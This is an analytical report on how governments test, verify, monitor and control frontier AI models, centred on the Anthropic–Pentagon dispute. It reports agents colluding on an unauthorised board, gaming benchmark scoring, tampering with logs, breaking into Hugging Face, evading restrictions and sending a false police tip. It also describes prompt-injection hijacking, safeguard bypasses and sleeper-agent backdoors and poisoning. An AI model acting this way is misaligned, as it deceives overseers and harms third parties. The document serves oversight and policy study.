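No federal law requires a developer to sign. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, which Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) identifies as Executive Order 14409, told agencies to develop a voluntary framework. The framework lets a developer give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

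Voluntary testing can still find serious faults. In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on a customer's behalf, and found two previously unknown security flaws. The testers at first thought attackers could not exploit them, but when they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent through text it reads, the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computers the agent was using in that session and impersonated the customer on websites where the customer had logged in. These details come from OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), and the company had an interest in showing that the partnership worked, though less in exaggerating a flaw in its own product.

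The centre has since weakened. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes a body with $10 million a year, no permanent head and a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and state agencies and allied governments cannot use results they have not been shown. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and influence, while critics fear that politics will affect its findings.

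Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with about eight times the American centre's budget. Its agreement with OpenAI is voluntary too. In December 2025 it summarised two years of testing. According to the department's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI staff needed only minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules, but several hours for a later-generation model. They still found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested, which a buyer is unlikely to learn from a vendor's form.

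The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in the US Congress on 10 November 2026, would make testing compulsory. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models before release, along with information about training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30 more, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. But a developer could release a model if the government missed the deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If the NSA had too few staff to finish its reviews in time, models could therefore be released without a completed review.

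### A simulated company network

In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber test so far. The test is a simulated network belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The company's corporate, management and research systems each had their own directory of accounts and permissions. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the builders did not plant a way in.

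Each model started with no login details on a computer connected to the network. Its goal was to recover the scrambled form of the research administrator's password, which would give it control of the research systems. It received no other guidance.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
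| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure fault ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The two models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automatic protection on its machines but no security staff watching it, and one standard Windows defence was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in a router's settings also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Other conditions may have held the models back. AISI said in its technical report that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide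 could all improve the results.

The test settles whether GPT-6.2 Astra can do the task. It succeeded in all twelve runs, so its success rate under these conditions is very unlikely to be below about 78 percent. OpenAI had rated Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks in September, and the result gives outsiders a reason of their own to believe that warning. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure proves less, because a model may be capable of more than it shows in a test. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up but cautioned that it did not show that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

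A purchasing agency needs to read such a result in light of how it plans to use the model. A ministry that wants Astra to draft letters learns almost nothing about their quality, but one that plans to run it as an agent inside its own network learns that, if the safeguards failed, the model might be able to take over systems it had no permission to use.

### How much a clean test proves

Most buyers care more about how often a model will do something wrong than about whether it can do something remarkable. Suppose an agency runs 3,000 independent trials of a benefits assistant and finds no serious failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)^3000, which equals 5 percent when p is about 0.001, or 0.1 percent. A higher failure rate would produce a clean test less than 5 percent of the time, so the agency can be 95 percent confident that the rate is no more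 than about 0.1 percent. Dividing three by the number of clean trials quickly gives the same answer.

At 100,000 requests a day, a failure rate of 0.1 percent means 100 failures a day. The true number could be zero, but the agency cannot confirm that from the test. To get the upper limit down to one failure a day, the agency would need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

This calculation assumes the trials are independent. If the testers wrote 30 questions and reworded each one a hundred times, the 3,000 trials might contain little more information than 30. The upper limit could then be nearly 10 percent, or almost 10,000 failures a day.

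It also assumes that the testers notice every failure. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to 0.2 percent. Failures are particularly easy to miss with agents, because an agent can reach the correct result through a bad process. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher, told the Associated Press that earlier methods would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight, and could miss a serious mistake along the way.

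The most damaging assumption is that the test prompts resemble real use. If the agency tested only typed applications, but 2 percent of real ones were scans of handwriting and the model got one in ten of those badly wrong, there would be 200 more failures a day, twice the supposed maximum. No number of extra typed prompts would have revealed them. The best remedy is to draw test cases at random from the agency's work, and to draw new ones as that work changes. Even then, the result would not cover an attacker who looks for the prompts most likely to make the model fail. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a good score can overstate how well they behave in use.

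### Correcting a model from outside

A test may show that a product makes more mistakes about some groups than others. If the vendor controls the model, the buyer can do little about this except adjust the outputs. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines what such adjustments achieve, using 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario.

Colleges buy early warning systems that predict which students will not finish their courses, so that advisers can contact them. Researchers tried six published kinds of correction on a research version of such a system. They did not inspect or retrain the model, because a vendor's contract would normally forbid it. Five corrections adjusted the model's scores using students' demographic groups, and the sixth trained a substitute model on the college's own data.

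The corrections moved errors between groups without consistently reducing the differences between them. Two of the corrections favoured groups already better off, because they used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged. Small, marginalised groups remained poorly served. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre" because the figures on the college's dashboard converge while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse.

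Part of the difficulty is mathematical. Suppose the college flags 300 students from each of two groups of 1,000 to treat the groups equally, but 200 students in the first group and 400 in the second will drop out. Even a perfect ranking of the students would flag 100 in the first group who need no help and miss 100 in the second who do. Access to the model would not remove this conflict between flagging equal numbers and flagging the right students, but it would let the college see which data the vendor used and how it defined success, and find faults that somebody could fix.

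The study covers one college and simulates the vendor's restrictions, so other systems may respond better. Still, an agency should not accept a single improved fairness score as proof that the people affected are better off. It can ask the supplier to count missed cases and false alarms separately for each group. An early warning system that misses struggling students does different harm from one that wastes advisers' time on students who don't need help, and a combined figure can hide the difference.

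### Two incidents that developers reported

Testing a model cannot reveal some facts about past events that only its developer witnessed. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and said they did so to steal solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. It then invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned from a total of six days on OpenAI's premises.

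About 1,200 agents, each supposed to be in a separate test environment, communicated through an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had found a cheat that worked across the whole test, ExploitGym. According to a summary by Greenblatt, they then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating and also tried to tamper with logs. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

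OpenAI's own report had identified the break-in, but the inquiry produced a different explanation, which affects how to prevent another one. Protecting the answers better might have been enough if the agents mainly wanted answers, but agents trying to understand and deceive a scoring system would still have had a reason to attack.

The inquiry was not fully independent of the company. OpenAI set the period under investigation as 7 to 13 July. It could also redact the report, although the investigators wrote that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. The three investigators had far too many records to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking, to analyse them. They did not notice the model lying, but Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes them as "not confident we would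 have detected it if it occurred".

Human spot checks could reduce that problem. If investigators compared 300 randomly chosen descriptions from the model with the original records and found no errors, they could be 95 percent confident that no more than about 1 percent of all its descriptions were wrong. The checks could still miss a few deliberately false descriptions of important records, so a second model from another developer would also be useful.

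In its report of 9 October 2026, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic said that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

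In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Without Anthropic's report, the police would probably never have learned that an AI had written the tip. Self-reporting is valuable for events like this, which leave no obvious trace outside the company. But Anthropic also decided how serious the event was and when to tell the people affected. The police were bystanders to an internal test, not customers, so a supplier's contractual duty to report incidents would not have helped them.

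Such reports also do not show how many incidents a developer failed to notice. In May 2026 METR used information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to document 44 cases in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. These cases show that the problem is not confined to one company, but 44 is a minimum count and cannot be used to calculate how often such incidents occur.

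### Proposals for outside auditors

METR wants developers to record such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The logs of the original incident can suggest a cause but seldom prove it. With this access, the researchers could test a suspected cause by repeating the episode with one condition changed, such as the scoring rule, to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

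Politicians have made similar proposals. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October 2026 would require independent audits before the most powerful models are released, and oblige developers to give auditors the access they need, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The framework has not become law, but Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Like the outside reviews Anthropic has promised, these audits will check compliance rather than safety.

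In September 2026 leading AI companies agreed with the White House to work with "independent auditors", who would assess whether systems behave as their designers intended. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* quotes the agreement. The administration has not explained how it will monitor whether the companies keep their promises. Under the current voluntary arrangements, a developer can limit an evaluator's access or stop using that evaluator.

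An auditor who depends on the developer for access, and perhaps for income, has reason to soften its criticism. Gottheimer raises a different objection, that outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. That is a good argument for keeping government testers, especially for classified work, but it does not justify leaving ordinary incidents to the developer. Cleared officials can test for dangerous abilities while outside auditors examine records and training. Neither check is much use to a buyer if the developer can end it because it dislikes a finding.

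### Whether the model served is the model tested

A test result applies only to the model version and settings tested. An agency that sends prompts over a network cannot see which version answers them. The host may have installed an update or switched to a compressed copy that costs less to run, without meaning to deceive anyone.

If the agency or its tester can access the weights, the simplest check is to calculate a hash, a cryptographic fingerprint of the file that changes if even one number in the weights changes. This works for open-weight models and some installations on government networks, but it proves only which file is on the disk, and the machine could be running a different one.

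Without the weights, an agency can send the service a fixed set of prompts and compare the answers with those saved when the model was tested. A model's wording varies from one run to the next, so the agency needs a statistical test of whether both sets of answers could have come from the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed one in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) that needed only about ten responses per prompt. Its median chance of detecting a change was 77 percent across a range of alterations. When they applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had published.

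That proportion is high enough to justify testing more than once. The method works less well against a provider trying to cheat. Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that checks based only on text worked poorly against subtle substitutions and providers that adapted to the test. For example, a provider might send recognisable test prompts to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. The probabilities a model assigns to each fragment of text give stronger evidence, but many services do not reveal them.

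Attestation avoids the need to guess from the answers. It works roughly as follows:

1. The tester records fingerprints of the weights and of the program that runs them.
2. When the agency connects, it sends the server a new random number.
3. A protected part of the server's hardware measures the software it has loaded. It signs the measurement and the random number with a secret key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
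4. The agency checks the signature with the manufacturer's certificate, and compares the measurement with the tester's fingerprints.

The random number prevents the host from sending an old proof. The agency's encrypted connection must also end inside the protected part of the server, because otherwise the host could attest one machine and answer from another. The measurement has to include the standing instructions and filters, since a host could change them while the weights still matched.

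The hardware can fail too. In October 2025, an attack called TEE.fail used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract signing keys from protected servers, which made it possible to forge proofs. The attack required physical access to the machines, so attestation remains a good defence against a distant attacker but is weaker against a dishonest host, which already has that access.

The larger obstacle for most agencies is having nothing to compare the measurement with. A developer can publish a fingerprint (a hash) of its weights and still keep them secret, since nobody can reconstruct a model from a hash. If a contract required a fingerprint for every version, and the tester's report included the fingerprint of the version tested, an agency could detect a model change on its own instead of relying on the contractor to announce it.

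## Finding out how the government uses the model

An agency can use a fingerprint to confirm that it is running the model it tested, but people outside the agency can't use it to learn what officials ask the model to do. Anthropic's terms for Department of Defense work prohibited mass surveillance of Americans. A ban like that protects people only if someone who would object to a breach can find out when one happens.

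Visibility of use is the ability to learn, from evidence, what an agency does with a model. Prompts and answers are the obvious evidence, but they often don't show the agency's purpose. A request to list everyone who visited an address reads the same whether the analyst is following a foreign spy or a protest organiser. An observer also needs to know which data the model could search and what the agency did with the answer.

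The developer, the cloud host, the contractor, the agency's own inspectors, legislators, judges and the public might each be able to see some of how the government uses the model. The companies have the most direct access to the systems but often know little about what a task is for, whereas an inspector can question the analysts and read their orders. Legislators and judges can demand documents if they know what to ask for. The public mostly depends on what the others disclose.

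### What Anthropic could see

The best evidence about how much a developer can see of the government's use of its model is a sworn statement by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. The government had good reason to try to show that Anthropic could see more than it said, but it did not rebut him.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that Anthropic cannot read the Department's prompts or the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitor gives them, so it has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) adds that the company cannot operate or access any monitoring system once a partner has deployed the model for military use.

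The court described the monitor but did not say who, if anyone, reads its scores. If the Department does, it already has an index of its riskiest prompts and could show it to an inspector without any new technology. A high score would not prove a breach, since legitimate military work often involves weapons and violence, but it would help the inspector decide which prompts to examine.

During the negotiations, Amodei told the Department that he knew of no case in which Anthropic's limits had obstructed a military operation. His statement supports the company's claim that the limits did little to hinder the Department, but it is weak evidence that the Department complied with them, because a limit would rarely obstruct anyone if nobody could monitor compliance.

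A developer can also learn about a use when a contractor asks permission. *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Anthropic upset White House officials in September 2025 by declining requests for exceptions from contractors who worked with federal law-enforcement agencies. The contractors wanted the exceptions for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. A developer finds out this way only if the contractor recognises the problem and asks before going ahead.

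### The question about the Maduro raid

In early January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela. Officials monitoring the raid had Claude on their screens through Palantir's platform, although Albergotti thinks the model played no meaningful part. An Anthropic employee's remarks to Palantir afterwards became one of the government's reasons for distrusting the company.

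According to the government, an Anthropic official discussed the raid with a senior Palantir executive at one of the companies' regular meetings. The executive concluded that the official disapproved of Claude's use, and told the Pentagon. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) quotes an administration official who said that Anthropic had asked whether its software was used, implying that it "might not approve if it was". A War Department official told Fox News that the question had alarmed the executive. Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, took the matter to Hegseth. In a podcast interview reported by Ma, Michael later said he feared the software might refuse a task in the next such operation and leave troops at risk, with no alternative supplier available.

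Anthropic called this account "false". Its spokesman said the company had not discussed the matter with partners, or expressed concerns to them, outside "routine discussions on strictly technical matters". When Hegseth raised the episode with Amodei on 24 February, Amodei again denied that Anthropic had voiced any such concerns, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). In a more neutral version from the Wall Street Journal, summarised in SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*, an Anthropic employee asked a Palantir counterpart how the model had been deployed.

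These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's denial does not rule out a technical question about the raid, and a Palantir executive could have heard disapproval in a question the speaker thought routine. But the public record does not include the speaker's name or exact words. Michael's account is second-hand, and most of the other officials spoke anonymously. The district court could not tell from the government's file whether the question concerned Claude's ability to do the task, the morality or legality of the operation, or something else. The court also did not name the operation in its account of the episode, so the link to the Maduro raid depends on press reports and Michael's interview.

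The government has a reasonable complaint even if the milder version is true. Michael's memorandum of 2 March called the use "clearly permitted" under the existing terms, and nothing public suggests that the raid involved mass surveillance of Americans or a fully autonomous weapon. If neither limit was at stake, an officer could reasonably wonder why the supplier was asking. Anthropic's best reply is that it had promised to limit certain uses but could not see any of them, so asking the contractor was one of the few ways to find out about them. It can also point out that Amodei had confirmed the company did not object to the use.

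The memorandum nevertheless listed the question among the reasons for declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The district court rejected this reasoning, holding that a vendor does not become a potential adversary by asking "probing questions". According to The National Law Review, the appeals court that upheld Anthropic's exclusion attributed the exclusion to the failed contract talks. On 18 November the government opposed Anthropic's request for a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In the meantime, a cautious supplier may decide it is safer not to ask such questions.

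A contract could make such questions less alarming by naming one official on each side and listing the few things a supplier may ask, such as whether one of its limits applied to an operation. The government could answer yes or no, without giving operational detail.

### Protecting secrets and noticing abuse

An "eyes-off" rule bars a supplier's staff from reading a customer's prompts and answers. Agencies have good reasons to want one. Prompts may contain tax records, informants' names or the plan of an operation, and a foreign intelligence service could recruit or hack the supplier's employees. A supplier might also use what it read to gain an advantage in negotiating its next contract. But the rule also prevents the supplier's staff from noticing abuse by reading prompts.

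Software can ease this conflict by scanning text that no employee reads and passing on only a warning. But even a warning reveals something. A supplier might infer from a sudden run of alerts about one country that an operation was near. The warning also has to reach someone willing and able to act on it.

**Inspectors general**, who investigate their own agencies, are the obvious candidates for finding out how the government uses a model. The Inspector General Act of 1978 gives them broad access to agency records, so they can request logs of model use without a new law. But they depend on agencies keeping usable logs, which should record each task's purpose and the data involved as well as the prompts. Their independence is also limited. The Secretary of Defense can stop an investigation that would expose sensitive operational plans or intelligence, though Congress must be told. In January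 2025, President Trump removed the Defense Department's inspector general and more than a dozen others without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires.

An inspector can check a project without reading every prompt. If 2 percent of the prompts break a rule, a random sample of 150 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. Sampling is much worse at catching a lone abuser. If only ten prompts in a million break the rule, the inspector would need a sample of about 300,000 for the same chance. Risk scores would be more useful in that case, since the inspector could start with the highest.

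**Cleared supplier staff** are part of OpenAI's agreement with the Department. OpenAI says the arrangement lets it run and update its own classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) and check independently that nobody crosses its red lines. Tillipman thinks this may be the most meaningful protection in the deal, at least on paper. Anthropic had Top Secret clearances for its facilities and personnel, so a lack of clearance does not explain why it saw nothing. Cleared employees can examine material that other staff cannot, but their employer wants to keep the contract, and secrecy law would prevent them from telling the public what they found.

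**A neutral holder of the logs** remains a proposal for AI models, but something similar exists for financial data. Under a 2010 agreement between the European Union and the United States, independent overseers, including an EU appointee, review the US Treasury's searches of bank-transfer records supplied by the company SWIFT. They can block a search that lacks a proper link to terrorism. The agreement shows that outsiders can supervise secret searches as they happen. But Europe had bargaining power because it could refuse to supply the data, and few AI developers have as much.

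An agency could encrypt each day's AI log so that only the inspector general could open it, then deposit a copy with another party, who would not need to read it. If each day's file included a fingerprint of the previous one, the inspector could detect a later deletion or alteration. The logs would not reveal work that officials did on another system that kept no log.

**Aggregate reports** already exist for some surveillance powers. The Director of National Intelligence publishes annual statistics on them. *Unopposed Motion* (2026), a court filing by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) in support of Anthropic, lists these statistics among its authorities. A comparable report on AI is only an idea so far, but it could count the tasks of each type and the answers that contained information about Americans. The Department's published user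 totals for GenAI.mil don't include either count.

The government also publishes **inventories of AI uses**, but mainly for civilian agencies. The filing cites entries from the Department of Homeland Security, such as a system for assessing risk at ports of entry and an immigration-enforcement tool called Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting. An inventory tells the public that a tool exists and roughly what it is for, so journalists and legislators can ask about it. It does not show whether officials kept to that purpose. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, where secrecy is greatest, do not have to publish their individual uses.

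### An intelligence task that spreads to citizens

Suppose a defence intelligence agency uses a model on a closed network to map the contacts of 100 suspected foreign agents. Anthropic's terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, so the task is permitted at first. Each suspect has 50 American contacts, and the analysts ask for a short profile of each of these 5,000 people. They then add location records bought from a broker and extend the search to the contacts' own contacts. If each of the 5,000 knows 100 other Americans, the search now covers up to 500,000 more people.

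No single prompt marks the change, because the analysts still ask the model to summarise links between named people and can describe every step as part of a foreign-intelligence investigation. The times below are rough estimates of how long each observer would take to notice the change.

| Observer | What might alert them | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts and supervisors | Their own instructions | At once |
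| Contractor | A request to connect the location records | Days, if its engineers do the work |
| Cloud host | A rise in traffic, with no sign of its purpose | Probably never |
| Developer without access, as with Claude Gov | Nothing, unless someone tells it | Probably never |
| Developer with its own filters, as OpenAI describes | Prompts or answers about Americans | Seconds to days, if the filter recognises them |
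| Inspector general | A sample of the logs, or a complaint | About a week with weekly sampling; otherwise months or years |
| Congress | A briefing, or an answer to a member's question | Months or years |
| Courts | Evidence in a lawsuit or prosecution | Years, if ever |
| Public | A leak or a declassified report | Years |

The contractor is better placed to notice changes in how the government uses the model than the table may suggest, because a new source of data is easier to spot than a gradual change in prompts. But it has little reason to report its customer. Albergotti writes that Palantir, on principle, does not control how the US government uses its technology. In the Maduro episode, a Palantir executive told the Pentagon about the developer's question. No publicly known contract term would have required Palantir to tell the developer about the Pentagon's use of the model.

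Congress often learns of such programmes because a member asks. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it had allowed warrantless searches of purchased location data from Americans' phones five times in two and a half years. Reports that Congress receives without asking can lack detail. When Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the law required him to tell congressional committees which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work. The district court found that he sent six identical notices that did not discuss this, and that Congress did not ask for more.

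Courts face a different obstacle, which is that people usually cannot prove a secret programme affected them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign-intelligence surveillance because the plaintiffs could not show that the government would certainly intercept their communications. The ACLU and CDT cite the case to argue that enforcement of the existing protections is "weak and susceptible to abuse".

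Even an observer with full access may accept the agency's interpretation of the law. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress expanded the government's power to obtain records relevant to terrorism investigations. In 2006 a secret court agreed that the law allowed the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Judges and some legislators knew, but the public did not find out until Edward Snowden leaked a court order in 2013. A federal privacy board concluded the following year that the statute did not authorise the programme.

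An inspector therefore needs a written limit on the task as well as a log. Tillipman suggests controls that treat information about particular Americans as a regulated event, even when it is a by-product of another task. For example, the agency could count the Americans in the model's answers each week and require a senior official's approval, with notice to the inspector general, before the total passed an agreed number. In the example above, the count would rise from 5,000 to as many as 500,000, and the inspector could see the increase without reading any names.

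## Who controls a model after it is delivered

Control of a model after delivery consists of five powers, often split among different organisations. For example, an inspector who finds that an intelligence search has spread to half a million Americans needs someone who can halt it, and that person may work for the agency, the cloud host or the developer, depending on where the model runs.

Seeing a model at work means reading its prompts and answers. Changing it means altering how the installed copy behaves by editing its weights, its standing instructions or the filters around it. Updating it means replacing it with a newer version. Stopping it means halting it in a way that whoever stopped it can reverse. Withdrawing it means permanently removing the customer's means of running it.

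### Five powers in four delivery modes

Any agency can close a program it no longer wants to use. The entries for stopping therefore name whoever can halt the service itself.

| Power | Developer's servers | Third party's cloud | Government's closed network | Public download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See | Developer, unless the contract forbids it | Agency; the host if its contract allows; often not the developer | Agency, and any contractor or host staff with access | Whoever runs the copy |
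| Change | Developer | Host and agency for settings; developer for weights | Agency and contractor for settings; in practice nobody for weights | Whoever runs the copy, weights included |
| Update | Developer | Developer supplies, host installs | Developer supplies, government approves | Developer publishes, each user decides |
| Stop | Developer | Host, sometimes at the developer's request | Agency, contractor or host | Each user, for their own copy only |
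| Withdraw | Developer | Developer or host | Government | Nobody |

The company that trained a model usually can't switch it off once it is running on a closed network, because the company has no connection to the machines. The cloud host and the contractor may well be able to, since their staff often run the computers and the software around the model.

Nobody can change a model's weights once it is on a closed network, because the developer can't access the copy and the operators lack the developer's training data and methods. The licence may also forbid the operators to retrain it. They can still change much of the model's behaviour by rewriting its standing instructions or connecting it to a new database.

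A model on a closed network can be updated only if the developer agrees to supply a new version and the government agrees to install it. The government has much less say when the model runs on the developer's own servers. There, the developer can adjust a filter overnight or retire an old version, and an agency without a contractual right to be notified may find out only when the model's answers change.

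A developer can end a government's licence to use a model on a closed network, but the model file remains on that network. To get it deleted, the developer has to persuade the government or win in court. The developer of an open-weight model does not know whom to ask to delete it, which is part of why copied software is hard to oversee.

### The Pentagon's risk memorandum

On 2 March 2026 Emil Michael, who had led the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic, set out the case against the company in four pages. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted his main technical claims. Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude, or alter its behaviour, during military operations. The model might also "drift", getting worse as Anthropic introduced new data. And the Department would be running a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. (A backdoor is a concealed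 way into a system, or a concealed trigger that makes it misbehave.)

Anthropic can disable a model on its own servers or alter it during an operation, so Michael's warning would have been sound for an agency that used Claude through those servers. But the Department was using Claude Gov through partners' platforms.

The district court found nothing in the Department's file to explain how Anthropic could access deployed copies of Claude. Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, had sworn that the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model, and that the model does not degrade or change by itself. Any new version is a replacement that the Department tests first, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests.

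The Department could have asked its own engineers and contractors to contradict him, but it offered no such evidence. It had also begun auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but its lawyers did not claim that the audit had found any. The government gave up the claim in the Washington appeal too, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

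Michael's concern about drift was more valid than the record suggests, but he blamed the wrong cause. A fixed model gets worse at some jobs as the world changes. If an enemy fields a new kind of drone, a model trained the year before will not know about it. The agency can supply some of the missing facts in documents, but eventually it will want a newer model.

A model's behaviour can change even when its weights do not. It can give different answers after a contractor edits its instructions, and an agent can do more damage after someone widens its permissions. The district court observed that many defence IT vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into their systems undetected. Nothing suggests that Palantir or Amazon would do this, but a department that feared sabotage during an operation should have worried first about companies whose staff could log in to the machines.

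### What the government can still reasonably fear

A developer can influence how a deployed model behaves without having access to it if the unwanted behaviour is already in it. The government relied on this argument after it dropped its claim about remote control. In a filing that the district court quoted, it warned that the company might secretly build its own moral and policy views into a model before handing it over.

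The same worry helped persuade the appeals court in Washington. Judge Katsas wrote that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that the court also cited Claude's earlier refusals, which Anthropic had since resolved.

The California court answered that the Department tests each model on the scenarios in which it plans to use it, and that the government had produced no evidence that these tests would miss anything Anthropic had introduced. This is a good answer for broad refusals, because testers would probably notice quickly if Claude declined to help with targeting.

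Testing is much less effective at finding a limit that someone has deliberately hidden. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. If a trigger like this appeared in one ordinary prompt in a million, a test of 3,000 such prompts would have about a 0.3 percent chance of including it, while anyone who knew the trigger could use it at any time.

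Outsiders might also be able to plant a backdoor by publishing web pages that end up in a model's training data. In October 2025 Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to plant a simple backdoor in both small and larger models. This research shows that a clean test result can't rule out a backdoor, but not that anyone has planted one in a model that a government uses.

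The argument applies to every supplier. At the hearing in May, Katsas called the model "unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both descriptions fit OpenAI's and Google's products equally well. In California, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model, and argued instead that it could not trust the company. Whether distrust justifies excluding a supplier is a legal question. The engineering concern about unpredictability supports more demanding tests for every supplier, and using a second developer's model as a cross-check wherever a hidden fault could kill people.

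Anthropic can also decline to supply its next model, even if its current ones run on a closed network. The Department's conduct suggests that this power matters. In April, weeks after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department, had begun deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model. The district court cited these reports. In October, 17 former national security officials told the appeals court that the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos, which has advanced cybersecurity abilities, illustrated what might be lost by excluding the company. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes their filing. They were arguing for Anthropic's side, but an agency would be unlikely to seek a model from a supplier it distrusts if the models it already had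 were good enough.

The appeals court treated possible future updates as another way for Anthropic to influence the system. Anthropic can't install an update by itself, because the Department decides when to deploy a new version. But a replacement becomes harder to refuse as the old model falls behind, so the Department's veto gives it less control than it appears to.

### What it costs to leave

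On 5 March the Department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days (by 1 September). Civilian agencies moved faster. According to the district court, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models from its systems by the end of the following week. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

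An office that uses a model only to draft letters can switch to another the next day. Replacing a model inside a larger product is much harder, because engineers have to rewrite the instructions, reconnect the data and test the whole system again. Trade associations supporting Anthropic told the California court that the government's actions had left "workflows thrown into disarray" and that some of their members would have to re-engineer what they sold to the government.

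The Department could have reviewed Claude's uses one at a time and kept the harmless ones. According to The National Law Review, the appeals court accepted the Department's preference for a "clean break" because a system-by-system review would have brought delay, expense and uncertainty. This suggests that the Department had no ready list of what depended on Claude, and an agency without such a list can't estimate how long it would take to stop using the model.

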